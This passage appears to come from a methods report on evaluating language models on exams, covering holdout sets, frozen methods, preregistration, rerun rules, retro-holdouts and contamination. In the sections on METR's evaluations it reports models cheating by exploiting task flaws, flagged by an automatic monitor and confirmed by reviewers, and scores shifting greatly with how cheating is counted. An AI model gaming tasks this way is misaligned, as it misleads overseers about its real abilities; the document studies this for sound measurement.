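| 1 | 0.202 | 0.079 |
| 2 | 0.290 | 0.130 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.112 |

On average, the gain on the tasks used for choosing was twice the gain on new tasks. The answer key can't explain this, since it covered none of the topics in the tasks used for choosing. Nor can a huge number of attempts, at least for the first search, which compared only seven prompts. Lumer and colleagues blame the small sample and noisy scoring, which seems right. Judging by how much the gains varied from task to task, an average over 24 tasks has a standard error of about 0.065.

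Mitra and Mahmud found a smaller gap. Over 17 searches, accuracy rose by 7.9 points on the questions used to choose among rewrites and by 5.2 on the test. Without MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark where the rewrites changed little, the gains were 15.0 and 8.9 points. Their division was not strict, because from the second round on they also gave the rewriting model results on the questions used for choosing.

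The kind of feedback also matters. When Lumer and colleagues replaced the separate scores for each aspect of a citation with one overall number, the average change on new tasks fell from a gain of 0.075 to a loss of 0.021. They ran only two searches of each type, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the result fits the advice to sort errors by cause.

An optimizer can also make prompts worse. *MAGE* (2026) reports a case with 30 training examples in which the optimized prompts scored 34.0%, while the original prompt scored 62.4%. The original prompt should therefore stay among the candidates until the end.

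Dividing the questions this way leaves few for each purpose. The International Network suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final evaluation, but notes that the absolute numbers matter more than the percentages. With 200 questions, the holdout exam would have only 40 to 60, too few for most claims about passing an exam. If the 200 are instead split equally between the two exams, an optimizer gets 50 questions for feedback and 50 for choosing among prompts, which is hardly enough to tell similar prompts apart. For a single exam, a person who revises the prompt by hand and keeps a log will often do as well as an optimizer. When Lumer and colleagues removed the answer key from the prompt and left only general rules, which anyone could have written, the prompt kept a little over half of its gain on 100 new tasks, and that remaining gain was not clearly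 distinguishable from zero.

### What to freeze

Once the evaluator stops, everything that could affect the holdout score has to be fixed and recorded. The prompt alone is not enough.

| Part of the method | What to record |
|---|---|
| Prompt text | Every character, including any system message, and the order of the options |
| Worked examples | Which ones, and in what order |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, output limit, reasoning effort, number of attempts per question |
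| Answer parser | The code that finds the letter, including what it does with two letters or none |
| Tools | What the model may use, such as a calculator or web search |
| Model version | The dated identifier, and the company that hosts the model |
| Scoring rule | Treatment of unusable replies, any voting, conversion to the exam's scale |
| Rerun rule | Which failures justify another try, how many tries, and what happens after the last |

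It is safest to freeze the program itself, because a description can differ from what the code does, as OpenAI's printed template did for most of its exams. The International Network recommends recording the commit hash, which identifies one exact version of a program's files. A last run of the frozen program on the nonholdout exam shows whether it works from start to finish and gives a score to compare with the holdout result.

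The model version is the hardest part of the method to freeze. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for detecting made-up references, used four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and only one had a dated identifier. The other three had aliases, which the company can switch to a new version at any time. Its open models ran through a service that may send the same request to different hosting companies on different days. If no dated version exists, the evaluator can at least run the holdout exam soon after freezing the method and record the date.

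*HALLMARK* also shows why the treatment of failed replies belongs on the list. When the model DeepSeek-R1 was tested on two sets of references, 180 of the 831 requests in the second set failed with a technical error, and the software recorded them as "uncertain". As a result, the share of real references that the model wrongly flagged seemed to fall from 62% in the first set to 32% in the second. An evaluator who decides how to count failed requests after seeing the score can choose the method that makes the result look better.

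### Preregistering for a model that doesn't exist yet

Without preregistration, outsiders have to take the evaluator's word that the method was final before the holdout run. Preregistration provides evidence because the researcher deposits the plan with a public registry, which records the date. In most sciences this works because the data don't exist yet. But a language model can be run at any time, so a researcher could try fifty prompts in private and then "preregister" the one that worked.

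Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose to use a model that nobody can have tried. Their concern is p-hacking, the practice of varying an analysis until it yields a significant result. The researcher

1. settles the whole procedure on current models;
2. registers it, along with a precise rule for which future models count;
3. waits for the first such model to come out;
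4. runs the registered analysis on it.

Their own registration also set rules for invalid replies. They would rerun each one once with the same settings and drop it if it failed again, and they would discard a model if more than half its replies were invalid.

Researchers tested the idea on two tasks where any finding would be false. In one, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020, before public chatbots, was written by AI. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The correct answer was the second day in about half of the pairs. The researchers ran 20 models with 11 combinations of prompts and settings, and counted a "hack" when models judged at least 3% of the reviews to be AI-written, or chose the second day in at least 53% of the pairs.

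On the next model released, the same combination failed to produce the false finding in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. Thomas and colleagues had registered their experiment before the last six models came out. Of seven hacks on the last model before registration, six failed on the first eligible model after it. The median wait would have been about ten days.

The diary result is less impressive than it seems, because many of these hacks were probably luck. Flipping a coin 100 times gives 53 or more heads about 31% of the time. About three quarters of all the valid combinations in that task missed the 53% mark, so a combination that had worked on one model was about as likely to fail on the next as any other. Thomas and colleagues chose the low threshold deliberately, to detect small shifts, and note that statistical significance would have required 59%. The protocol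 stops lucky results from reaching publication, but these figures provide little evidence about whether it stops a prompt that reliably pushes models toward one answer.

A researcher could get around preregistration by registering many plans and reporting only the one that worked, although registries try to block near-duplicates. Waiting for a newer model without registering a plan would not help, since four of the six later models could still be hacked with at least one combination.

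For exam scores, the proposal solves a different problem from the holdout exam, because it tests a new model on the old questions instead of the same model on new ones. A prompt that says Jupiter orbits beyond the asteroid belt will help the new model with the same question too. Evaluators also can't use the proposal to measure the model they want to know about today. They can still borrow its registration step by depositing the frozen method, with its rerun rule, before they open the holdout exam.

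### When a holdout exam stops being one

A holdout exam stops being a holdout when anything learned from it influences the method, even if the file is still labeled "holdout". This happens when someone reads the questions and then edits the prompt, checks the score halfway through and changes the method in response, or runs two finished versions and publishes the better one.

In *Option-Aware Retrieval and Task-Specific VLM Adaptation for Medical VQA*, Kirscher, Koser and Pirk (2026) describe a competition system that answers questions about medical images. They set aside 220 cases, 200 of them multiple-choice, and used them to choose the add-on weights they had trained for the model, the prompt, a confidence threshold and the text fields for looking up similar cases. They picked one early version from 20 candidates. They say openly that their sets are "development holdouts, not independent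 test sets".

The final system got 188 of the 200 multiple-choice questions right, or 94.0%. In the organizers' own preliminary evaluation it got 93.2%, so reusing the questions did little visible harm. One reason is that the big improvements were real. The system went from 50 correct answers without any special training to 170 in an early version, and then to 188. The late choices hardly mattered. The confidence threshold, for example, affected only two answers and left the total unchanged. But the 94.0% has a standard error of 1.7 points, so inflation of two or three points is still possible.

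They also tried a partial repair, splitting the 200 questions into five groups and scoring each group with a threshold chosen on the other four, which gave 92.5%. As they point out, this corrects only for the choice of threshold, because they had already used all 200 questions to choose the prompt and the weights. Recalculating the score on the same questions can't undo that. Once evaluators have tuned on a holdout exam, they can keep using it as a nonholdout exam, but they need a new holdout exam for the final score.

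## Scoring the holdout exam once, and when a rerun is justified

Running the holdout exam "once" means the evaluator doesn't change the method after seeing its score. The evaluator may still ask the model each question several times, as long as they decided before the exam how many times to ask and how to combine the answers.

Suppose a model always gets 42 of an exam's 60 questions right, always gets 12 wrong, and gets the other six right half the time. It will average 45 correct answers, or 75%. Single runs will vary around that average with a standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points, and the mean of five runs will vary by only 0.9 points. An evaluator who plans from the start to publish the mean of five runs gets a steadier score with no bias. Publishing the best of the five would overstate the score by 2.3 points on average. But more runs can't make up for having few questions. As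 an estimate of accuracy on all comparable questions, one run has a standard error of 5.6 points, and the mean of five has one of 5.3.

The number of runs can even depend on the results if the evaluator corrects for it. In a 2024 example protocol from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, an evaluator wants to be 95% confident that a model is below a danger threshold, but the confidence interval still includes the threshold. The evaluator may keep rerunning all the tasks until the interval lies below the threshold, but has to correct for early stopping, because each check of the results is another chance to stop on a lucky one. If the model is exactly at the threshold, a single check has a 2.5% chance of wrongly clearing it. Without the correction, five checks, each after another equally large and independent batch of runs, raise that chance to about 7%.

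Several models can take the same holdout exam, but the exam becomes less independent with each one. If the evaluator sees that the first model lost marks on geometry and adds geometry advice to the second model's prompt, the exam is no longer a holdout for the second model, even though that model has never taken it. Evaluators can slow this loss of independence by keeping the frozen method for all later models, or by telling prompt writers only the total scores.

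### The AMC reruns

OpenAI reran two of its holdout exams for GPT-4, the AMC 10 and AMC 12, after fixing a bug that had limited the length of the model's responses. Both exams are 25-question American mathematics competitions for high-school students. There was good reason for the fix, because a model that runs out of space halfway through a calculation can't get the mark even if it was about to reach the right answer.

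The rerun can't have inflated GPT-4's AMC 10 score much, because the version with image input got 5 of the 25 questions right, which is what guessing among five options would give. GPT-3.5 got 6. The rerun may have mattered more on the AMC 12, where GPT-4 got 10 questions right with image input and 8 without. Those two extra answers moved its estimated percentile range from 19th–40th to 45th–66th, so if the fix added even two correct answers, it changed the result a lot.

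Readers can't tell how many answers the fix recovered, because OpenAI doesn't give the earlier scores or the number of replies that the bug cut short. It also doesn't give the old and new length limits. The fix restored the planned method if the software had applied a lower limit than OpenAI intended, but it changed the method after a holdout run if the intended limit turned out to be too low for mathematics. The word "bug" suggests that the software applied the wrong limit. It is also unclear whether low scores prompted the search for a bug, and whether OpenAI looked for the same fault in its other exams.

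Both competitions should have had a nonholdout exam too. Either the bug also shortened replies on that exam and nobody noticed, or it got into the code later. If it got in later, a final run of the finished program on the nonholdout exam would probably have caught it.

### Two ways of reading the letter

The second departure, the mismatched code for extracting answer letters, affected far more exams. OpenAI discovered it only after the evaluation. The software read most letters directly from the explanations, but the model chose its letter in a separate step for:

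- all the GPT-3.5 runs;
- GPT-4 on the SAT reading and writing sections and the USABO, a biology olympiad, with and without image input;
- GPT-4 without image input on SAT Math, the GRE, the USNCO (a chemistry olympiad) and three AP science exams.

Some comparisons in the results table therefore mix two methods of getting the model's answer letter. On the quantitative part of the GRE, GPT-4 scored 163 with image input and 157 without, but the images may not account for all six points because the method also differed.

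OpenAI left these scores unchanged because it believed the effect was minimal. That is plausible for the large gaps between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. A similar separate step raised the scores of open reasoning models in Jo and colleagues' tests. If the step raised scores here too, it did so for GPT-3.5 on every exam, so GPT-4's lead would be slightly understated. The small differences between GPT-4 with and without images are less reliable.

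If OpenAI had kept the explanations, it could have checked this with little compute by having the model choose a letter after each one and counting how often that letter differed from the one OpenAI had scored. The model would not have had a second chance at the questions, because it would not have written any new explanations. OpenAI reports no such count.

### A repair worked through

Suppose an evaluator freezes a method with an output limit of 4,000 tokens. On a holdout exam of 60 questions, the model gets 36 right, or 60%. The evaluator then sees in the log that eight replies were cut off at 400 tokens, before the model had given an answer, because of a typo in the program. The evaluator corrects the limit and asks those eight questions again. The model gets five of them right, so the score rises to 41 out of 60, or 68%.

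This repair is defensible because the evaluator had no choices to make. The right limit was recorded before the run, and anyone could identify the affected replies by their length, without the answer key. The evaluator asked all eight questions again and kept every result, including three wrong answers. If the program had found a letter in an unfinished reply and scored it as correct, the evaluator would have had to ask that question again too.

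The repaired answers were also about as accurate as the others. The model got 36 of the 52 finished replies right (69%) and five of the eight repaired ones (63%). Getting all eight right would have been a little suspicious, because the chance of that is about 5% if those questions were as hard as the rest, and questions that need long replies are often harder.

The other 16 wrong answers have to stay. Suppose the model gets four of those questions right half the time. Asking all 16 again would correct about two answers and add 3.3 points, while questions the model had answered correctly by the same kind of luck would not be asked again.

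The evaluator can't rewrite the prompt either. Perhaps the model overlooked the word "EXCEPT" in five of the 16 questions. Telling the model to restate such questions was a sensible change on the nonholdout exam, but here it would fit the method to the mistakes on this exam, and the exam would no longer be a holdout.

The case is harder when the evaluator chose a 400-token limit because it had been enough on the nonholdout exam. The program then ran as planned, so raising the limit would change the method. The frozen method's score is 60%. The evaluator can add that eight replies were cut off at the limit, and that the score would have been between 60% and 73% if they had all finished.

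### Looking for bugs only after a low score

Evaluators can bias scores upward even if every fix they make is correct. Suppose one bug lowers the score by 5 points in 20% of evaluations, and another, such as a grader that accepts any reply mentioning the right letter, raises it by 5 points in a different 20%. If nobody looks for bugs, the errors cancel on average. But if evaluators investigate only disappointing scores and fix every bug that lowered one, published scores will be 1 point too high on average.

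Rerunning a whole exam can also change the score by chance. In the earlier example of a model with six uncertain questions, if an evaluator finds a bug every time the score is below average, fixes it and publishes the second run, the score rises by 0.8 points on average, even if the bug had no effect.

METR's November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max found problems that could make the score too low and others that could make it too high. It measured the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, that the model is expected to complete half the time. METR read many of the failed runs of an earlier version of the model and identified seven problematic tasks. Some assumed tools that the model didn't have, and others had ambiguous instructions. METR also looked for cheating, in which a model exploits a flaw in a task instead of doing the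 work. An automatic monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs, and human reviewers confirmed 14 of them.

| Treatment of confirmed cheating | All tasks | Without the seven problematic tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 2 h 42 min | 3 h 28 min |
| Counted as success | about 3 h 50 min | about 5 h 15 min |

Checking only the failures would have raised the estimate, and checking only the successes would have lowered it. METR used 2 hours 42 minutes as its main estimate. It calls removing the seven tasks "a highly biased procedure" because it had investigated only failed runs. Removing them also raised the earlier GPT-5's time horizon by about 28%, the same as for the new model, so the comparison between the two models didn't change.

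How cheating is scored can matter much more than this. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours with cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours with cheating counted as success. METR followed its standard rule and counted cheating as failure, but published both figures.

Information from outside the results can also be a reason for a rerun. During the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation, METR learned that a bug might have affected the version it was testing and that it should ideally repeat its tests. METR published only results collected after that notice, except for some that it labels as coming from an early version.

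Some errors don't require a new run. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in the statistical formula behind its time horizons without needing new results. Faults in the test questions are more serious. In January 2026, METR (2026) changed or removed some tasks that were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. It gave the revised set a new version number and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models that had estimates from the old set. An evaluator who finds wrong answers in an exam's key can similarly correct the key and score every model again.

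### When the main worry is a score that is too low

METR's 2024 guidelines for testing dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could carry out a cyberattack on its own, allow many more repairs. If a clumsy prompt makes the score too low, people may treat a dangerous model as safe. Someone who steals the model can improve the prompt or train the model further, and if the model is public, thousands of users will try different approaches. METR therefore wants the score to reflect what others could get out of the model with moderate work, without the evaluator having to do all that work first.

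The evaluator has two sets of tasks, a development suite that serves as the nonholdout exam and a test suite that serves as the holdout exam. The evaluator uses the development suite to work on the prompt, tools and training, then runs the test suite and sorts the remaining failures into three kinds.

| Kind of failure | Definition | Example | Repair during the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Easy to fix, and the fix works for nearly all tasks | The software cuts off part of the instructions | Yes |
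| Real | No obvious fix | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Normally no |
| Tradeoff | Easy to fix for one task, but the fix may do harm on others | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Only if the evaluator chose this during development |

METR gives three ways to handle a spurious failure on the test suite. The evaluator can fix the cause and rerun the task, correct the model's mistake and let it continue, or count the run as a success.

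If a model refuses to answer a question about viruses on an ordinary medical exam, it should get no mark, because a doctor using the same product would get no answer either. METR, by contrast, counts refusals as spurious failures, since a small amount of further training would probably remove them.

This much freedom to make repairs could let evaluators push the score in either direction, so METR suggests several checks. Someone reads every test run that fell short of the best score and writes down why the model failed. An outsider can then review whether the evaluator classified the failures properly. METR also lists warning signs, such as a score that drops significantly after the evaluator excludes or repeats runs, because a developer who wants a model to look safe would gain from a lower score. Another is a much higher score on the development suite than on the test suite, especially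 if the model also fails in different ways on the two. This can mean that the evaluator has fitted the method too closely to the development tasks. METR then suggests testing a less specialized version of the method to see whether the fitting has made the model worse at the test tasks.

An exam evaluator should watch for the same gap between the holdout and nonholdout scores, but can still publish the holdout score as a fair estimate for the frozen method. In a test for dangerous abilities, a low holdout score is a problem because a method better suited to new tasks might have revealed more ability.

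METR describes its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". When it published them, it had not yet run a full evaluation this way or tested whether the three kinds of failure behave differently. On a companion page, METR labels the material version 0.1 and warns that the score will be too high if evaluators wrongly treat failures as spurious.

METR later tried the classification on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Of 152 failed runs, it judged 78 (51%) to be spurious, 68 (45%) real and 6 (4%) tradeoffs. In a small experiment, staff took ten failed runs in which the model had jumped to an unsupported conclusion. They had the model retry from that point until it took a step without this fault, then let it continue. Four of the ten runs then succeeded.

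Six of the ten runs still failed after the repair, which is a reason not to count spurious failures as successes automatically. Three of those six failed because the model began repeating itself, which might also be fixable. But METR describes no comparison group of failed runs that got a second try without the repair, so some of the four successes may have been luck.

METR's more recent practice is closer to an exam. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page METR last updated in May 2026, describes fixing spurious failures on a small development set before moving to a larger test set, with six runs for each task. METR restarts runs when its infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing, and several people review suspected cheating. The page doesn't mention correcting the model's own mistakes during the test or counting failed runs as successes.

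### A rerun rule for both aims

People usually publish exam scores to show that a model can do something, and danger test results to show that it can't. A rerun is therefore suspicious when it raises an exam score or lowers a danger score. A rule that covers both kinds of test has to apply the same standard to reruns whether the score goes up or down.

METR's guidelines already contain most of such a rule. For successes that look undeserved, METR would change and rerun a task only if a clear bug made it differ from its specification, or if new attempts by people showed that it had become much easier. The first of these conditions also fits the repair of the 400-token limit, where the program differed from the method on record. Combined with the need to check good and bad results equally, it leads to this procedure:

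1. Before the run, list the technical faults that will justify a rerun, and how to detect them without the answer key.
2. After the run, check every reply for these faults, whether it was right or wrong and whether the total was high or low.
3. Fix only what made the run differ from the frozen method. Ask all the affected questions again, and keep the new results even if they are worse.
4. Publish the scores from before and after the repair, and the number of questions affected.
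5. Leave refusals and other failures of the model in the main score. If the test is about danger, add a second, higher estimate that assumes someone could fix them.

If a fault turns up that nobody listed in advance, a colleague who hasn't seen the scores can decide whether it made the run differ from the frozen method.

In the worked example, the main score after the repair is 41 out of 60, or 68%. If three of the remaining wrong answers were refusals, counting them as correct gives an upper estimate of 44 out of 60, or 73%. A threshold of 70% falls between these two scores, so the evaluator can't claim that the model passes or that it is safely below the threshold. Chance alone gives the main score a standard error of about 6 points, so either claim would need a longer exam.

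## What evaluators do when there is no second exam

Sometimes only one suitable exam is available because the exam board has released a single paper or a second one costs too much. For example, when OpenAI tested GPT-4, it had no nonholdout exam for the semifinal of the USABO, the American biology olympiad, or for its questions from the Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment Program (MKSAP), which doctors use to review internal medicine.

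### Borrowing a method from another exam

OpenAI ran each of these exams once, using the method it had chosen by iterating on AP Biology. As with an ordinary holdout exam, this avoids inflating the scores, because OpenAI chose the method without seeing how it did on either exam.

The borrowed method may not suit the new exam, however, and the score will then understate what the model can do. For example, OpenAI put the images from AP Biology's multiple-choice questions directly into the prompt, but its staff described the biology olympiad's images in words, which could matter. It also ran the olympiad on a version of GPT-4 from December 2022, two and a half months older than the one it used for the other multiple-choice sections.

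AP Biology may also have been too easy to show which method was best. The final GPT-4 got 58 of the 60 multiple-choice questions right (96.7%). If the nonholdout exam went similarly, OpenAI had about two mistakes to learn from. The same model got 74.7% on the MKSAP questions, so a better method could have raised the score much more there, but OpenAI didn't test whether one existed.

A general method often transfers well to other exams. Medprompt, which Microsoft researchers developed on medical questions, also beat a plain prompt on exams in law and accounting. An evaluator can reduce the remaining mismatch by reading the new exam's official instructions and inventing a few questions in its format. If some questions have two correct letters, for example, the evaluator can use invented ones to check that the answer parser handles them. The evaluator should also decide in advance which exam's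 method to borrow. Trying both the AP Biology and AP Chemistry methods on the olympiad and publishing the better score would inflate the result again.

Borrowing a method takes almost no effort, and it works best when the claim is that a model reaches at least a certain level, because a better method could only raise the score. For example, GPT-4 scored 87 out of 150 on the olympiad, at or above the 99th percentile of the human candidates.

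### Dividing one exam by rotation

An evaluator with 60 questions could use 30 for tuning and 30 for the final score. But at 75% accuracy, a score on 30 questions has a standard error of 7.9 percentage points. Cross-validation makes better use of the questions by using each one for both tuning and scoring, in different rounds.

Suppose the evaluator has written ten prompts without looking at the exam. The evaluator runs all ten on all 60 questions and divides the questions into six groups of ten. In each round, one group is set aside, the prompt with the most correct answers on the other 50 questions wins, and only its answers on the ten hidden questions count. In this invented example, only prompts B and D ever come close to winning:

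| Hidden group | B, right on the other 50 | D, right on the other 50 | Winner | Winner's score on the hidden ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 38 | B | 8 |
| 2 | 40 | 38 | B | 8 |
| 3 | 41 | 38 | B | 7 |
| 4 | 40 | 38 | B | 8 |
| 5 | 41 | 39 | B | 7 |
| 6 | 38 | 39 | D | 7 |

The hidden scores add up to 45 out of 60, or 75%. An evaluator who picked the prompt with the best score on the whole exam would have reported prompt B's 48 out of 60, or 80%. B's lead came from group 6, where it got all ten questions right. When those ten were hidden, B no longer looked best, so its lucky score on them wasn't included in the 75%.

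The evaluator has to choose the prompt again in every round for this to work. A common mistake is to pick B using all 60 questions and then score it group by group. That gives scores of 8, 8, 7, 8, 7 and 10, which again add up to 48. The rotation has changed nothing, because the evaluator still used all 60 questions to choose B.

The same rule covers every other step that uses the questions. If someone reads the mistakes on all 60 and writes a new prompt, that prompt contains information from every group, and the person will still remember the mistakes in later rounds. Cross-validation therefore suits a fixed list of prompts or an automatic optimizer. A fixed list needs no extra runs of the model, while an optimizer has to run six times, starting afresh with only 50 questions each time. Questions that share a passage have to stay in the same group, as they would with two exams.

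The resulting 75% estimates the performance of the whole procedure of taking the best of these ten prompts. It may be slightly low, since each choice used 50 questions instead of 60. The evaluator can still use B afterwards, but should expect it to score about 75% on a new exam. The standard error is roughly 5.6 points, the same as for a 60-question exam, although the rounds aren't fully independent because they share most of their questions. An evaluator who dislikes the result, adds five prompts and rotates again is back to adaptive reuse.

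### Writing a second exam afterwards

If an exam has been public for years, someone can write a new one to match it. Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, call the new exam a retro-holdout and give a procedure for checking that it matches the original. They applied the procedure to TruthfulQA, a public benchmark of questions that can lead a model to repeat popular errors.

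They wrote new questions for the benchmark's "Misconceptions" category and recommended basing each one on a randomly drawn original. They didn't use a language model, so that no model's tendencies could affect the questions. They also left out the benchmark's "adversarial" questions. The benchmark's developers had chosen these by keeping only questions that a certain version of GPT-3 got wrong. That version is no longer available, so nobody can filter new questions the same way.

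The new set had to pass four tests:

| Test | Procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Run models trained before the original came out on both sets | Gaps of 1.2 to 3.3 points for three models, all within the margin of error |
| Machine classification | Train a small language model to tell old questions from new ones | 53.7% right, where guessing gives 50% |
| Human classification | Show people two old questions and a new one, and ask for the new one | 31.3% right, where guessing gives 33.3% |
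| Similarity of meaning | Compare how alike the questions within each set are with what random reshuffling produces | No significant difference |

Passing a test means only that it found no difference between the two sets of questions. The margins of error on the difficulty test ranged from 2.8 to 8.0 points, so it could have missed a moderate difference. The test also has to use old models, which are weak, and sets that are equally hard for them may differ in difficulty for a strong model. Haimes and colleagues tried to compensate by giving the old models solved examples and several guesses per question.

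The researchers then ran twenty newer models on both sets. Some scored up to 16 points higher on the public questions. The gap was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B, a small open model. These gaps are larger than most of the inflation measured from tuning, but they have a different source. The researchers gave every model the same standard prompts, so they can't have fitted the method to the public questions. The gaps come from any effect the public questions had on the models during development, plus any difference between the two sets that the tests missed.

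Haimes and colleagues go further than the evidence when they conclude that developers will "game" evaluations if nobody oversees them. A benchmark that people copy and discuss online can enter the training data without anyone intending it, and this can produce the same gap in scores as deliberate gaming.

The checks are still valuable because a new test that looks like the old one may not match it. Another team wrote GSM1k, a set of school mathematics problems modeled on the popular GSM8K, and found that some models scored up to 13% lower on it. GSM1k failed when Haimes and colleagues applied their checks to it, so some of that drop may come from differences between the questions rather than contamination.

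An evaluator who has tuned a prompt on the only available exam can use a simpler check of whether a new exam is equally hard. If it is, a plain prompt fixed before the tuning began should score about the same on both. If the plain prompt scores 70% on both exams, while the tuned prompt scores 80% on the old one and 74% on the new one, the tuning produced a real gain of about 4 points and inflated the old exam's score by about another 6, allowing for chance error in each score. Fox and colleagues made the same comparison in their study of clinical notes.

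Writing a retro-holdout takes a lot of experts' time, and it doesn't stay useful for long. Parts of the new TruthfulQA questions reached the web on January 1, 2024, so Haimes and colleagues consider them reliable only for testing models whose training data ends before that date. That excludes every current model. The effort makes most sense for a benchmark that many people rely on and that will never have another official edition.

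### Waiting for the next sitting

The organizers of many exams and competitions write new questions every year. MathArena, a project that tests models on new mathematics competitions, depends on these questions. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) reports results for more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions in 2025.

The evaluators usually tested models within hours or days of a competition and flagged any model released after the problems. They evaluated each model once per competition, using its developer's recommended settings without further tuning. In that evaluation, the model attempted each problem with a numerical answer four times, and its score for the problem was the average.

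Models scored higher on older competitions. The researchers compared the 2024 and 2025 versions of the AIME, a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad, and used human contestants' scores to adjust for differences in difficulty. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 exam than expected from their 2025 results, and one early reasoning model scored about 40 points higher. The gap was much smaller for the HMMT, a less famous tournament run by students at Harvard and MIT.

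Questions on a new exam sometimes resemble ones already online. Balunovic and colleagues found similar versions of 8 of the 30 problems from the 2025 AIME, and of one from the HMMT. Most were easy, and the researchers judge that they didn't affect the overall results.

A single competition also has few problems. At 90% accuracy, a score on 30 problems has a 95% interval of about ±11 points. Over the four main competitions, which had 130 problems, the published interval for GPT-5 is ±2.4 points, but that figure treats the four answers to each problem as independent. A strong model tends to get the same problems right every time. If its four answers to each problem were always all right or all wrong, the interval for its accuracy on comparable problems would be almost ±5 points.

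#### How new is new enough

An exam should be newer than the model's release, not just newer than its stated training cutoff. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) uses the International Physics Olympiad of July 2025. The agent's model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, has a stated knowledge cutoff of January 2025 but came out in February 2026. Developers often build several releases on one round of initial training and add newer data later, and that data could have included the olympiad. The same doubt applies to Ku's perfect LSAT result, which also relied on training cutoffs.

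Even if a model was released before an exam, researchers may have used the exam to adjust how they trained the model further. *Seirênes* (2026) presents a training method that improves models' reasoning by having them practice on problems with added distractions. The researchers started from open models released in September 2024 and August 2025, and tested the results on the AIME and HMMT of February 2026. One model's AIME score rose from 5.3 to 17.8, and another's HMMT score from 31.9 to 39.4. The release dates make it implausible that the original models had learned the problems, but they don't show whether the researchers looked at these scores while still adjusting the training method. We could rule that out only if the method were also older than the exams.

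#### Last year's exam as the nonholdout exam

A team can get both kinds of protection by tuning on last year's exam and scoring on this year's. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *ScienceArena*, using science olympiads. On four contests from 2025, they compared asking a model to solve a whole problem at once with asking for one part at a time, with the earlier answers still visible to the model. Asking for one part at a time gave higher scores in all 16 combinations of model and contest, with gains ranging from half a point out of 60 to 60 points out of 320. They then used this format for four contests from 2026, where GPT-5.5 had the highest average score, 93.3%.

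The choice of format can't have inflated the 2026 scores if the researchers based it only on the 2025 contests. Even on the 2025 contests, sixteen wins out of sixteen are unlikely to be luck. Zhao and colleagues still decline to call the 2026 results a strict holdout, because they don't know the training cutoffs or exactly when each version they tested became available. They accept only Gemini 2.5 Pro as a strict holdout case, because it came out in June 2025, a few weeks before that year's physics and chemistry olympiads. It scored just above the gold-medal mark in both.

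The grading is harder to trust than the choice of format. A language model marked the written solutions, and its totals on the 2025 physics and chemistry olympiads came within one point of former medalists' totals. But the researchers had adjusted the grader on those same solutions until it agreed with the medalists, for instance by adding the medalists' reasoning and rules for known problem cases. The one-point figure is therefore a nonholdout score for the grader. Medalists would have to mark some of the 2026 solutions to show how well the grader does on new ones. Zhao and colleagues recommend such spot checks for important comparisons.

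New questions also leave each team free to choose its method after the exam comes out. Cruz and Aji (2026), in *LLM Olympiad*, propose a stricter event. Teams would submit finished models before anyone outside a small committee knew the tasks, or even what kinds of task to expect. The organizers would publish a hash of the encrypted tasks beforehand, run every model with the same software, then publish the tasks and the code. If a scoring bug turned up, they would disclose it, fix it and rerun every entry. This would remove most opportunities for tuning, but it depends on finding enough people to write good tasks in secret.

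The main drawback of waiting is the delay, since a developer that wants scores on the day it releases a model can't wait months for the next olympiad. The next exam may also be too easy to be useful. On the 2026 physics olympiad, six of the fourteen models that Zhao and colleagues tested scored 29.75 out of 30.

### Tuning and reporting on the same exam

Some evaluators choose their prompt and settings on the same exam they report, and say so. Bommarito and Katz (2022), in *GPT Takes the Bar Exam*, tested GPT-3.5 on an official practice version of the bar exam's multiple-choice section. They ran the exam 107 times with seven types of prompt and various settings. The prompts asked for a single letter, a best answer and a backup, or a ranking of the options, and some also asked for an explanation. The abstract gives the headline score, 50.3%, as the result for the "best prompt and parameters".

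The best prompt asked the model to rank its top three choices, and only the first counted for the main score. The researchers ran this prompt 41 times with different settings, such as the temperature and "best of", which made the software generate several answers and return the one with the highest average probability per token.

| Setting | Value | Average score | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0 | 49.86% | 5 |
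| Temperature | 0.5 | 50.19% | 18 |
| Temperature | 1 | 49.79% | 18 |
| Best of | 1 | 49.51% | 15 |
| Best of | 2 | 50.27% | 14 |
| Best of | 4 | 50.20% | 12 |

Changing the temperature moved the average score by 0.4 points, and changing the "best of" setting moved it by less than 0.8, so choosing the best value of either could have inflated the headline score only slightly. That score is 0.3 points above this prompt's average of 50.0% across all 41 runs.

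The type of prompt mattered more. Bommarito and Katz report that many of the prompts gave similar results but the top-three ranking improved the score "substantially". They don't know why. A later paper, *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024), gives 42% to 46% as the range to use for averages over all the prompts and settings. The winning prompt scored roughly 4 to 8 points above that range of averages.

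Some of that gain may have been luck. If the practice exam had about 200 questions, like the real one, and the prompts' errors had a correlation of 0.8, the best of seven equally good prompts would have scored about 2 points too high. That is less than the observed advantage, so the top-three prompt was probably better, though perhaps by less than it seemed.

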